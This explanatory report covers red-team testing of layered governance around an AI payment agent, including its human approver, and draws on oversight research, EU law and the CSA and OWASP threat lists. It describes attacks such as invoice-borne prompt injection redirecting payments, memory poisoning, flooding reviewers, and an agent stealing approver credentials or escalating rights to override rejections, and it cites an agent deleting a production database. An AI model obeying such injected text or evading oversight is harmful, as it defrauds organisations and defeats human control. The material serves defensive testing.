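# Red-team testing of layered AI governance systems and of the people who operate them

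## What is a layered AI governance system, and what does a red team test in it?

A layered AI governance system is a series of technical and human controls around an AI system, called governance layers, each of which can prevent, catch or stop a harmful action. Organisations use several layers because every layer has gaps, and a later one may catch an action that an earlier one missed. A red team attacks the layers, with the owner's permission, to find out which ones work. The employee who approves or rejects the AI system's proposals is one of those layers, so a test that leaves this person out covers only part of the system.

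### The layers around a payment agent

A company might use an AI agent to prepare its supplier payments. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using software tools. This one uses the invoice inbox, the purchase records and the payment system. It reads an invoice, compares it with the order, looks up the supplier's bank account and drafts a payment. A human approver in the finance department then releases or rejects the draft. Harm here means that money goes to an account that is not the supplier's, or that the company pays for something it never ordered.

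The layer closest to the agent's actions is the model's trained rules. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and to rank its user's instructions above text in a document. These rules should keep the agent from following a line in an invoice that tells it to redirect the payment. Because the rules are learned tendencies, a model that nearly always follows them may still fail on an unusual case.

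Input and output filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that scan the text entering and leaving the main model. An input filter should catch the suspicious line before the agent reads it. An output filter should catch a draft that leaks bank details or has no matching order.

Permission rules are limits in the surrounding software on what the agent can do. The agent may draft payments but not release them, may read the supplier register but not edit it, and may not propose anything above a set amount. Because these limits do not depend on the model's behaviour, they should hold even when the model has gone completely wrong. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, recommends controls of this sort on an agent's autonomy, its access to tools and data, and the outside services it can reach.

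An automated monitor checks the record of the agent's actions, during the work or shortly after it, for actions that are individually within the rules but look odd together, such as five payments just under the limit to an account added to the register yesterday. Whatever gets past the earlier layers reaches the human approver, who should catch problems the records don't show, such as a supplier that went out of business last spring or goods that never arrived at the warehouse.

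The remaining layers deal mostly with failure. The stop procedure lets someone halt the agent and freeze the queue. An incident team then calls the bank, traces other affected payments and works out how the bad one got through. Management sets the payment limit, decides how many drafts an approver sees in an hour, and reads the incident reports. It should also catch safeguards that lapse over time, such as a filter that staff switched off in a busy quarter and never switched on again. Organisations divide these layers differently, so the number varies.

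Human oversight therefore happens at more than one level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or blocks a single output. In systemic oversight, someone tracks aggregate results over days or weeks and redesigns or retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the payment company, the approver would do the first, an engineer who notices that the agent mismatches more invoices each month would do the second, and a compliance officer would do the third.

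### Red teams and test suites

The term "red team" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop simulation in 1812 in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran Cold War simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams against classified computer systems. Few people in AI outside military and security circles knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

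Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teams now probe only the model, which they call the micro level, and neglect the macro level, which is the whole system, including its software, data, procedures and people. In the payment example, a model-level test checks whether the model obeys an instruction buried in an invoice, while a system-level test checks whether money leaves the company's account. If the model obeys, a permission rule may still block the payment. If the model behaves correctly, an approver may still release a payment that the monitor had flagged, after a convincing phone call.

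Majumdar and colleagues would also start red teaming much earlier than most companies do, when someone first proposes the system, by asking whether the job needs AI at all. Their argument about good practice draws on cybersecurity experience and systems theory. It does not show how many more failures a system-level exercise would find.

A test suite is a fixed set of test cases with expected results, usually sorted by type of attack. One case might be an invoice whose bank account differs from the one in the register. The expected result might be that the software blocks the draft, or that the approver rejects it and contacts the supplier. Staff can rerun the cases after a software update or a change in working hours and compare the results with the earlier ones.

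In open-ended attack, skilled people work without such a list, trying whatever they think might work and changing course after each failure until time runs out. They can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to write down, but another team in another week might find different ones, so their results are a poor measure of change over time. With a suite, developers can tune a system until it passes every case but remains weak elsewhere. The two methods work together well enough if each new weakness that the attackers find becomes a case in the suite. Majumdar and colleagues argue that much of what is now called AI red teaming could be structured and automated in this way.

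Repeating a test works a little differently for each layer. A permission rule gives the same answer every time. An AI model may respond differently to identical input, so a single run provides little evidence. A human approver remembers last month's fake invoice, so tests of people need new cases of about the same difficulty.

### Why the operator counts as a layer

An operator is the person who approves, rejects, escalates or stops what the AI system does. In the example, the operator is the approver. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger risk management scheme, and measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, naming an approver in an organisation chart achieves nothing by itself. They also warn that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of control, in which people are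 responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

A test should specify what the operator has to achieve. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding forms. In a handover, the agent reaches a case it can't handle, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar format, and the operator takes over. In error detection, the agent shows no sign of trouble, and the operator has to notice that the draft payment is wrong. In synergy, the operator has to stop the bad drafts and let the good ones through, so that operator and agent together outperform either alone. A test made up only of bad payments can't measure synergy, because an operator who rejected everything would score perfectly.

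*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treats evaluation as necessary because organisations reach effective oversight only by repeated adjustment. The measures it lists include whether people detect erroneous outputs and whether they then override them. Attackers also target people directly, through phishing and impersonation, which has long given security testers another reason to include people in their tests.

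The most commonly discussed weakness of this layer is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote an older definition from psychology, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, so laziness is a poor explanation for the bias. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A more reliable agent can therefore make the person approving its work less careful. Sterz and colleagues also mention the opposite error, in which people trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override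 correct outputs.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gathered evidence on the problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

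The Spanish figure alone does not show how carefully officers checked the system's results. Officers who checked every case carefully and found the system right 95% of the time would produce the same figure as officers who checked very little. Telling the two groups apart requires cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The radiology experiment included such cases, and a test suite for operators includes them deliberately.

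### Four conditions for effective oversight

A missed payment shows that the human layer failed, but not why. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to look for the reason. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, the person knows of both the risk and the action, the person can carry out the action, and the person wants to. They define an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a sufficient degree.

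Epistemic access, meaning knowledge of the system and the situation, need not be complete. The approver has to be able to recognise a bad draft and know what to do about it. The system's explanations may or may not help. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

Power to intervene, or causal power, means that the person's action changes the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Organisations can also create pseudo-options without any technical fault. For example, between 2014 and 2019 Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little training, and some local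 managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and monotony both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The test driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television programme on a phone. Investigators faulted the driver's distraction and also the company, whose system did too little to detect or limit it.

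A person has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly, with due regard for the other interests at stake. Someone can lack them without malice. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review. An approver at the payment company is in a similar position if their bonus depends on paying every invoice within two days.

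Several pressures affect more than one condition. If an approver has only a few seconds per draft, knowledge suffers first, and in extreme cases the chance to act disappears too. Sterz and colleagues think accountability can work in either direction, because people who must explain themselves may pay closer attention, but people who must file a report after every override may override less. The framework is a conceptual analysis, and the group deliberately leaves open how much of each condition is enough, since that depends on the setting.

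Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they have knowledge, power and self-control, so an approver who lacked any of these was not morally responsible for the payment that went through. The EDPS, drawing on accident investigation, similarly warns against using operators as scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. A red team therefore tests the operator's screen, workload and authority as well as their alertness.

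The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency is close to power to intervene, so a test based on the EDPS list alone could miss an approver who has full authority to reject a payment but can't concentrate on it at the end of a double shift.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers only AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also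 be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers knowledge and power in some detail. It covers self-control only as awareness of automation bias, and its list does not include intentions. An approver who is aware of the bias can still have too many drafts to review carefully. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the awareness duty for falling on the provider without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias, and finds the duty hard to enforce.

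These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and a year later for high-risk AI inside regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III fields. Paying suppliers is not among them, so the company in the example would probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

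No provision on oversight or staff training in the AI Act expressly requires an organisation to test the operators themselves. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duty of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not specify a test, though one could argue that a deployer cannot know who is competent without one. The separate duty on AI literacy, which reaches beyond high-risk systems, has become weaker. It used to require a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff, though without mandatory exams, as the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explains. Since the Omnibus, organisations need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator,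 the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that they need not guarantee any individual's level.

The United States comes closer for its own government. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists sufficient training and assessment of human operators among those practices. Either a written quiz or a staged attack could count as an assessment, and the memorandum does not cover private companies.

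Other guidance suggests ways to check human oversight. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British data protection regulator's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option to consider. Singapore's framework proposes that organisations audit how effective their human approvals are, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*.

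The EDPS paper goes furthest in substance, though it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It discusses a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand over control in an unusual case, that operators know what to do, and that human review can make up for a defective system. Its examples are well-known failures chosen to illustrate each point, so they show that such failures happen but give little evidence of how often. The paper recommends regular external audits of how much operators depend on the system's output, and simulated anomalies during their work. It cites airport X-ray screening, where software already places images of fictional threats among real bags and immediately tells screeners what they caught and missed.

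## How are attacks sorted into types?

A test suite for the payment agent might contain three hundred cases, but the total alone doesn't show whether they cover many weaknesses or one. Testers therefore sort the cases into attack types, which are groups of attacks that share a target or a method. They can do this in several ways, each of which reveals different gaps in coverage.

An invoice with a hidden line that tells the agent to pay a different account can be sorted in several ways. Sorting by target puts it with attacks on the agent's instructions, and shows whether any cases target the agent's memory or the approver. Sorting by what the attacker does to the system puts it under tampering, with cases in which someone alters the supplier register. In a list by stage, the invoice is the attacker's way in, and other cases should begin later, with the false payment draft already in the approver's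 queue. In a list by management level, the hidden line is a matter for technical staff, while a decision to halve the number of approvers belongs to the directors.

### Twelve categories for testing agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes security guidance, released its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. Huang (2025) led the work, with contributors from the CSA and OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security. The guide is written specifically for red teams and has twelve categories, most of which correspond to a part of the system that an attacker might target.

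| Category | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Whether the agent rejects commands from unauthorised sources and gives up temporary rights when a task ends |
| Checker out of the loop | Whether a human or automated checker learns of unsafe operation in time to act |
| Critical system interaction | Whether safeguards hold when the agent controls physical equipment or vital digital systems |
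| Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether the agent keeps to its task when someone alters or muddies its instructions |
| Hallucination exploitation | Whether checks catch the agent's false output before later steps build on it |
| Impact chain and blast radius | How far damage spreads from one compromised agent |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Whether false data changes the agent's decisions, and whether staff can restore a clean version |
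| Memory and context manipulation | Whether information leaks between sessions, and what happens when the agent loses context |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Whether agents accept false messages from one another |
| Resource and service exhaustion | How the system behaves when computing power, memory or service quotas run out |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether tampered outside software gets into the agent |
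| Untraceability | Whether investigators can reconstruct from the logs who did what |

The category about checkers is the most closely related to human oversight. At the payment company, the agent might draft payments to new accounts that add up to an unusually large total in one afternoon, and the test would check whether the approver is told. Huang divides this category into seven groups of tests.

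Threshold tests push the agent past a set limit. They measure how quickly the alert arrives, how often it fails to arrive, and whether it has enough detail for the checker to act on. Testers repeat these tests while an outside service is slow or down. Engagement tests measure how often the system asks the checker for a decision and whether it passes the matter on when the checker takes too long to answer. In failsafe tests, nobody is available, and testers measure whether the system falls back to a safe state and how long that takes.

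Anomaly tests count the unusual events the system misses and the normal ones it wrongly reports. In channel tests, testers cut the connection between the system and the checker to see whether a backup, such as text messages, works. Explanation tests assess whether a checker can quickly understand why the system exceeded a limit. Feedback tests assess how accurate routine status updates are and whether a checker's correction changes what the system does next time.

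Nearly all of these measure what the system does. The engagement tests cover how clear and usable the checker's screen is, but none of the seven groups measures the checker's judgement. The system would pass even if a checker received every alert within seconds and released every payment anyway.

Huang also does not cover how to rank risks or, for the most part, how to fix them, so a company that works through the guide ends up with a list of weaknesses and has to decide for itself which ones matter. Huang describes some of the test methods as emerging practice, and a few may need tools that are still under development.

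### The OWASP lists and the human reviewer

OWASP's lists include attacks on the reviewer's judgement. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes seventeen threats and groups them under six questions about the system: whether the agent decides its own steps, whether it relies on stored memory, whether it acts through tools, whether the system uses authentication (verifying who its users and services are), whether it depends on people to function, and whether it consists of several agents. Each "yes" adds a group of threats, so a company can see which threats apply to a design before anyone writes a test. If the payment company later lets its agent remember past invoices, the memory threats will then apply.

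The question about people leads to two threats. One of them, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", targets the reviewer's limited attention. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker creates more requests than the reviewers can examine and adds artificial time pressure. In another, the attacker makes the review screen hide important information. In a third, the attacker introduces inconsistencies until the reviewers no longer know which results to trust. A test for this threat would measure how the approver's rejection rate for bad drafts changes as the queue grows.

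"Human Manipulation" attacks exploit the reviewer's trust in the agent. In OWASP's example, which could also happen at the payment company, an attacker's text leads an AI assistant to replace a supplier's bank details, and the user trusts the assistant and makes the transfer. A test for this type of attack would measure how often approvers release a draft with false details when the agent tells them it is correct.

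*Are You Sure?* (2026) explains how this differs from ordinary phishing. People are sceptical of an unexpected email, but someone who has handed a task to an agent is primed to trust what it returns. If so, an approver's good record in phishing exercises may be a poor predictor of how they handle a misleading draft.

OWASP (2025) published a shorter list in December 2025, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with more than 100 contributors. Its ninth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, is the one about reviewers. Microsoft, whose AI red team helped review the list, describes this type of attack as the abuse of trust and of "authority bias", the tendency to accept whatever seems to come from an authority.

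Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present all ten entries as lessons from real use. For six of them they name an incident or a demonstrated exploit, such as the coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database. They name none for the ninth entry. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a case for it but doesn't say where or whether it happened. In this case, a false entry in an AI assistant's memory corrupts its check of the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance operator that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment.

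The CSA and OWASP lists agree on most technical matters. Both include altered goals, abuse of permissions, poisoned memory, tampered outside software and failures that spread from one agent to the next. Unlike the CSA list, OWASP's Top 10 has separate entries for unexpected code execution and rogue agents. The CSA list has categories for resource exhaustion and untraceability, which are among OWASP's seventeen threats but have no entries of their own in the Top 10.

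The important difference for the approver is what goes wrong. The CSA mainly tests for an alert that never arrives, and OWASP adds a queue that is too long and an explanation that misleads. A missing alert requires a backup channel, a long queue requires fewer drafts per hour, and a misleading explanation requires a supplier register that the approver can consult without going through the agent.

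A high rank in a top ten does not mean that an attack is common. OWASP also publishes a list for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, like the hidden line in the invoice. It would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it.

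According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP based three-quarters of its ranking on a vote among practitioners and the rest on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. The two differed most on misinformation, meaning wrong but credible output, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. A company that allotted its test cases by the vote would write many for hidden instructions and few for the confident mistakes that an approver has to catch. The databases probably undercount human failures too, since they record software flaws and are unlikely to include an approver who releases a bad payment on a busy afternoon.

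### A threat model of the overseer

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) starts with the person who oversees the AI system. It argues that an organisation that adds human oversight also gives attackers something new to attack. To find the weak points, it treats oversight like a computer application and applies threat modelling, a standard security procedure in which the analyst describes the system, lists the threats, chooses countermeasures and checks the result for omissions.

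The description is a data-flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom. Their diagram has six nodes: the users, the AI system, the overseers, the oversight software, the overseers' superiors, and an external advisory board. At the payment company, the overseer is the approver, and the oversight software is the screen that displays the drafts. The AI system sends operating data to the overseer, who can send back corrections or a command to shut down. The oversight software turns the data into decision support. Users can report problems straight to the overseer, superiors send instructions and receive reports, and the advisory board sends guidelines.

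Five lines in the diagram mark privilege boundaries, where the rights on each side differ. Security analysts usually mean rights such as writing data or running software, and Ditz and colleagues add the right to intervene. One boundary lies between the users and the AI system. The other four separate the overseer from the users, the AI system, the superiors and the advisory board. A tester can examine these boundaries one at a time, including the easily forgotten one between the superiors and the overseer, which a forged instruction from the finance director would cross.

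Ditz and colleagues then mark the users' login, the overseers' login and the superiors' access as places where an attacker could get in. Data could leak out through the AI system's output, the response to an overseer's login, or the reports to superiors.

The scheme next lists nine assets, the things that need protection. It classifies two as physical, the overseers' login credentials and the users' sensitive data. The other seven are abstract. Three of these, confidentiality, integrity and availability, are the classic aims of computer security. The remaining four are the conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Including these conditions lets a tester connect an attack to the reason oversight fails. Their inclusion is not independent support for them, since Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both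 papers.

The group finds the threats using STRIDE, a checklist created at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

**Spoofing** means acting under a false identity. The obvious target is the approver's login, which an attacker might obtain by phishing or intercepting traffic. Ditz and colleagues count this as an attack on self-control as well as confidentiality, because the system records the intruder's actions as the approver's. They also consider an AI agent that obtains the credentials and approves its own work, which would bypass oversight altogether. Testers check whether a stolen login is enough to release a payment.

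**Tampering** is the malicious alteration of data or of a system's behaviour, for example through prompt injection or poisoned training data. It damages integrity, and also epistemic access, because the approver's idea of how the agent behaves is now wrong. A test can measure how long someone takes to notice the change.

**Repudiation** covers forbidden operations that are hard to trace because of poor record-keeping. Ditz and colleagues include bribery, which corrupts an overseer's intentions, and coercion, which takes away an overseer's control over their own actions. Testers check whether they can tell from the logs who released a payment, and whether that person could have altered the logs.

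**Information disclosure** means someone reads data without permission. The most likely targets are the data that pass between the AI system and the overseer, and between the overseer and the oversight software. For the payment company, these would include the limits and review rules, which a fraudster could then plan around. Testers measure what an outsider can read.

**Denial of service** makes a system unavailable. If the approver's software goes down, the approver loses epistemic access, and if the network link to the agent fails, the approver loses causal power. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a clinic where an AI system assesses retinal scans. The scanner can run on its own, so after an attack on the clinic's network the staff could still carry out emergency examinations, but without effective oversight of the AI system. To test the payment company, a red team would cut the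 link to the agent and observe whether it stops drafting when nobody can check its work.

**Elevation of privilege** means gaining more rights than one should have. If the agent gained rights similar to the approver's, it could overwrite a rejection, and the approver would lose causal power without knowing it. Testers check for this by seeing whether a rejected payment stays rejected.

The analysis is conceptual, and the group did not carry out any of these attacks. They call their list a starting point and say each organisation should add its own hardware and software. They also suggest rating each threat by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. Once oversight is in operation, they would add models that trace an attack through its stages, such as the cyber kill chain or MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For a fraudulent invoice, the stages might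 be its arrival, the agent's reading of it, the false draft, the approval and the transfer. Sorting by stage shows where the company could still have stopped the payment.

### Testing the decisions of management

A company can defend its approver against all six kinds of attack and still have been wrong to rely on one approver. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) sorts red teaming by what is tested and who needs the results. Penetration testing examines networks and applications for the security department, and AI red teaming examines a model's behaviour for technical teams. Governance red teaming tests, for a risk or board committee, whether oversight works under attack. Strategic red teaming, Janssen's own subject, tests the assumptions on which the board approved the AI system.

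The model has six components. At the payment company, mission-alignment testing would check whether the agent serves a real need or whether the company bought it because competitors had one. Assumption mapping would list everything that has to be true for the plan to work, for instance that one approver can check sixty drafts an hour. Dependency stress testing would examine what happens if the agent's supplier fails or raises its prices, and how the company would switch to another. Economic-fragility testing would recalculate the savings with higher costs and slower adoption. Regulatory-exposure simulation would establish whether anyone knows the legal duties and is responsible for meeting them. Accountability-boundary testing would identify who can explain, override and correct a bad payment.

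The red team then grades the evidence for each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. If the figure of sixty drafts comes from a sales presentation, it is graded as asserted, and Janssen would not let a board base a decision on it. A trial with real approvers could raise its grade to tested. The team reports to an independent board committee, and management may correct factual errors but not soften the findings.

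Unlike the lists of attacks, this accounts for failures without an attacker, such as when an unrealistic workload overwhelms the approver. But the model takes a lot of work, and Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tried it in real boardrooms. Janssen would reserve it for major commitments, so a small firm with one payment agent might only write down its assumptions and grade them.

### A table of attack types and layers

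A company can combine these lists with its own layers in a table. In the invented example below, each cell contains the question that a test answers. A dash marks a combination that makes little sense, and a blank marks one that the company has no test for.

| Attack type | Model and filters | Permission rules | Monitor | Approver | Stop and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Does the agent ignore it? | Does the software block drafts above the limit? | Does the monitor flag the new account? | How many redirected payments does the approver reject? | How long does it take to freeze the queue? |
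| False entry in the supplier register | – | Can the agent edit the register? | Does the monitor flag the change? | Does the approver contact the supplier? | |
| Misleading reason for a payment | Does the filter catch claims that no record supports? | – | | How many bad drafts does the approver release? | Can staff recall the money? |
| Too many drafts | – | Does the hourly cap hold? | | Does the approver reject fewer bad drafts? | Does anyone pause the agent? |
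| Stolen approver login | – | Does a release need a second check? | Does the monitor flag unusual hours? | | How fast can staff lock the account? |

The monitor's cell is blank in the row on too many drafts, perhaps because the engineers think of workload as the finance department's business and the finance department has never heard of the monitor. The monitor looks for odd payments, so it may raise no alarm when a hundred ordinary invoices arrive in an hour and the approver falls further behind. A list of attack types alone would not have revealed this gap, because the company does test for overload in other layers.

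An approver whose login has been stolen might well notice payments that they never released, provided that the screen shows recent releases under their name. The approver's cell in the row on stolen logins should therefore hold a test rather than a dash, even though an intruder with that login seems to bypass the approver entirely. Writing the test would force someone to find out whether the screen shows those releases.

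### Where the categories fail

Many attacks fit several types. OWASP's invoice fraud belongs under human manipulation, but it also involves a manipulated goal. Ditz and colleagues place prompt injection under both tampering and repudiation. OWASP concedes that misaligned behaviour, in which an agent pursues its goal by harmful means, partly overlaps with errors that build on one another. Such overlaps do little harm when people are looking for ideas, but they distort the count, because a company that files one case under three types appears to have tested three things. It can avoid this by using a fixed rule to give each case one main type and listing the others as secondary labels.

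Published categories also change. In its 2026 list for language models, OWASP renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" and widened it, as Invicti notes, from a model's hidden instructions to include other hidden material, such as descriptions of its tools. A company that compares its pass rates under this heading in 2025 and 2026 would be comparing different sets of attacks. It's safer for a company to keep its own stable labels and map them to the current lists.

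Other problems fit none of the types. The denial-of-service class in Ditz and colleagues covers computers and networks, not an overloaded approver. Even if the class were extended to a person's attention, the countermeasure they propose, filtering network traffic, would not help someone with four hundred genuine drafts to read. STRIDE also has no obvious place for an agent that tells the truth but mentions only the facts in favour of a payment, though OWASP's entry on trust comes closer to covering this. An approver whose bonus depends on speed may also release bad payments without any attack. A test suite therefore needs a row for cases that fit no type, drawn from open-ended attacks and real incidents. If several cases in that row are similar, they should probably have their own type.

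A full table can also mislead. OWASP's seventeen threats and the eight layers around the payment agent make 136 combinations, and a team under pressure to cover them all may write one easy case for each. The only test of the approver against hidden instructions might then be a crude forgery that anyone would catch. A filled cell shows only that a test exists, so the table should also give the number of cases, their difficulty and the latest result. The ratings for ease and damage that Ditz and colleagues suggest would help the team decide which cells need fifty cases and which need only two. Even with good results in every cell, the table covers each layer separately, while a real fraud has to get past several in a row.

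## How is an exercise planned and run without doing harm?

An exercise is a planned session in which a red team attacks a system while the organisation records how its layers and staff respond. The red team may work through a test suite, attack freely, or do both. Preparation begins with written permission, and the exercise ends with a debrief in which everyone involved reconstructs what happened. The planners also have to prevent the test from affecting real operations, because the company loses money if a fake payment draft reaches its bank.

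### Permission and limits

The payment company can give permission to attack only what it owns. It owns the approval screen and the payment rules, but the model belongs to a developer, the supplier register may run on a cloud provider's computers, and the bank runs the system that moves the money. The company has to get these firms' agreement or replace their systems with copies. Its suppliers haven't agreed to take part, so the red team invents a supplier rather than using a real one's name or phone number.

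The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends that planners define the system, the parts exposed to attack, the scenarios and the rules of engagement, which set out what the attackers may do, to whom and when. The company might let its red team send false invoices to a test inbox on two named afternoons, and phone the approver's office line posing as the invented supplier. It might forbid the team to call the approver's private phone, pose as the bank or move any money.

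Some effects are hard to undo, even when the software has an undo function. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that people have still read a recalled email and still received a reversed refund. They are writing about what an agent may do without review, but a planner can apply the same reasoning and treat every message to an outsider as permanent.

### Attackers, defenders and a control group

Most exercises have three groups. The red team attacks. The defenders are the people whose layers are under attack, here the approver, the engineer responsible for the monitor, and the incident team. The control group, often called the white team in security, runs the exercise. Its members know the whole plan, introduce each event at the set time, and play any outsiders, for instance by answering the phone as the invented supplier. They can also stop the exercise immediately.

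The attackers should not be the only people who can halt the exercise, because they want to see whether their attack works. The control group needs someone who knows payment work well enough to notice a fake draft in the wrong queue, and someone with the authority to freeze the real queue. It also keeps a list of every false item in the exercise. Real fraud can occur during the exercise, so when the approver reports a strange invoice, the control group has to find out within a minute or so whether it is on the list. Participants also need a way to stop the exercise, such as an agreed phrase that works whoever says it.

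### Tabletop, simulator or live system

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a scenario without touching live systems. The leader might announce that forty payments to one new account went out overnight, and ask who does what next. An hour of this can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to freeze the payment queue on a Saturday. The exercise can't show whether the approver would have noticed the payments, because the leader pointed them out.

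A simulator is a working copy of the approval screen, with invented invoices and a payment connection that sends no money. The approver makes actual decisions at a realistic pace, so testers can measure what the approver catches and how long the decisions take. But the approver usually knows someone is watching, and may check more carefully than in normal work.

On the live system, the workload, the software and the bank are all real. Only a live test can show whether the stop button halts the agent that the company uses. Live tests of the operators' judgement, through inserted test cases or covert tests, have separate methods and difficulties. A cautious company starts with a tabletop exercise, fixes the problems it finds and then moves on to a simulator. It saves the live system for questions it can't answer with the other formats, and runs those tests in a quiet hour when the queue is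 short.

### Five phases for attacking an agent

Darapaneni and colleagues divide the attack on an AI agent into five phases. The testers look for harmful actions rather than harmful text, because an agent can answer politely while sending confidential data through one of its tools.

| Phase | What the testers do | Example at the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Capability probing | Compare what the agent can do with what its documentation lists | Look for tools that the agent can use but nobody has declared |
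| Boundary testing | Try to push the agent past its limits on authority, data, resources and time | Submit an invoice above the payment limit |
| Multi-step chains | Plant something, trigger it later and trace how it spreads | Put a false note in the agent's memory and follow it into next week's drafts |
| Tool-call fuzzing | Send the agent's tools malformed, extreme or simultaneous inputs | Enter a negative amount |
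| Control validation | Attack the filters, the automatic stops and the human reviewer | Find out whether a misleading note wins over the approver |

The last phase tests the controls themselves, including the circuit breaker, a rule that halts the agent when, for example, its spending or error count passes a limit. Testers try to do damage while staying just below that limit. For systems in which one agent hands work to another, Darapaneni and colleagues add a check for ways the receiving agent could end up with more rights than the sender had. They also have testers report a second finding if they can't tell from the log how an attack succeeded.

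The book turns this method into a laboratory task of four to six hours. Students build a three-agent complaints system for a public office, attack it, and try to explain each failure using only the log. The fifth phase goes further than most technical schemes by including attempts to manipulate the reviewer, but it has no rule for scoring the reviewer's decision, so each test case must include one.

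### One test case in full

A test case should be complete enough for two control groups to run it the same way and reach the same score. The invented case below tests whether an approver accepts a changed bank account because the agent offers a reassuring reason.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
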